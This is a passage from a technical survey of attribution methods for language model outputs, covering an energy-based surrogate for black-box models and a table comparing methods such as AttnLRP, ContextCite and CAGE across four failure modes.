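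Testing every pair of tokens avoids that problem but takes 124,750 forward passes for the same prompt. Adding words to a blank prompt takes fewer passes, and each of the two words would then raise the log-probability by 2.00. However, a nearly blank prompt is unlike the model's training data.

### Models with closed internals

Developers who use a commercial model often can't see its gradients, attention weights or probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on the model's prompts and replies. This network gives each pair a number called an energy, which should be low if the reply fits the prompt. During training, it compares real pairs with mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt paired with part of the reply to another.

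A smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen part of the reply. If S is the selected set, R the other prompt sentences and Y the chosen part, training minimises

E(S, Y) − E(R, Y) + a penalty for selecting many sentences,

where E is the energy. The selected sentences should fit the reply well, and the others should fit it badly. After training, the network scores a reply in one pass without contacting the commercial model.

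The method measures whether a sentence fits the reply, not whether the model used it. In the photosynthesis example, the passage fits the answer "leaves" even if the model didn't use it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. An optional step updates the energy network with replies to shortened prompts, which adds some evidence from intervention. If a user can still send edited prompts to the model, removing a selected sentence and reading the new reply is a more direct check of whether the model used it.

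### Which failures each method addresses

None of these methods solves all four main problems with token scores. The comparison also includes HETA, CAGE (which follows paths through the generated text) and ContextCite. "Generated text" means influence that passes through what the model writes before the answer.

| Method | Saturation | Interactions | Generated text | Choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
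| AttnLRP | Handles activations and normalisation, but not the attention softmax | Splits joint effects between tokens | No | User chooses a logit or a foil |
| Grad-ELLM | Avoids only the output softmax | No | No | Logit of the next token |
| Fisher Scope | Avoids only the output softmax | No | No | Whole distribution, with no token to choose |
| AT2 | Learns from the effects of removal | No | No, but can score written reasoning as a source | Original reply or part of it |
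| Value zeroing | Handles large changes to one token | No | No | User chooses what to measure |
| Leave-one-out removal | Handles large changes, but misses redundant tokens | No | Only if the model writes a new reply | User chooses what to measure |
| ContextCite | Handles large changes to many sentences | Averages them into single scores | No | Original reply or part of it |
| HETA | Partly, mostly through masking | No | No | Two of its three parts ignore the chosen token |
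| CAGE | Depends on the base method | Depends on the base method | Yes, with constant weights for each step | Depends on the base method |
| Energy-based surrogate | Doesn't use the model's gradients | Doesn't measure them | Possibly, but only as a correlation | User chooses sentences in the reply |
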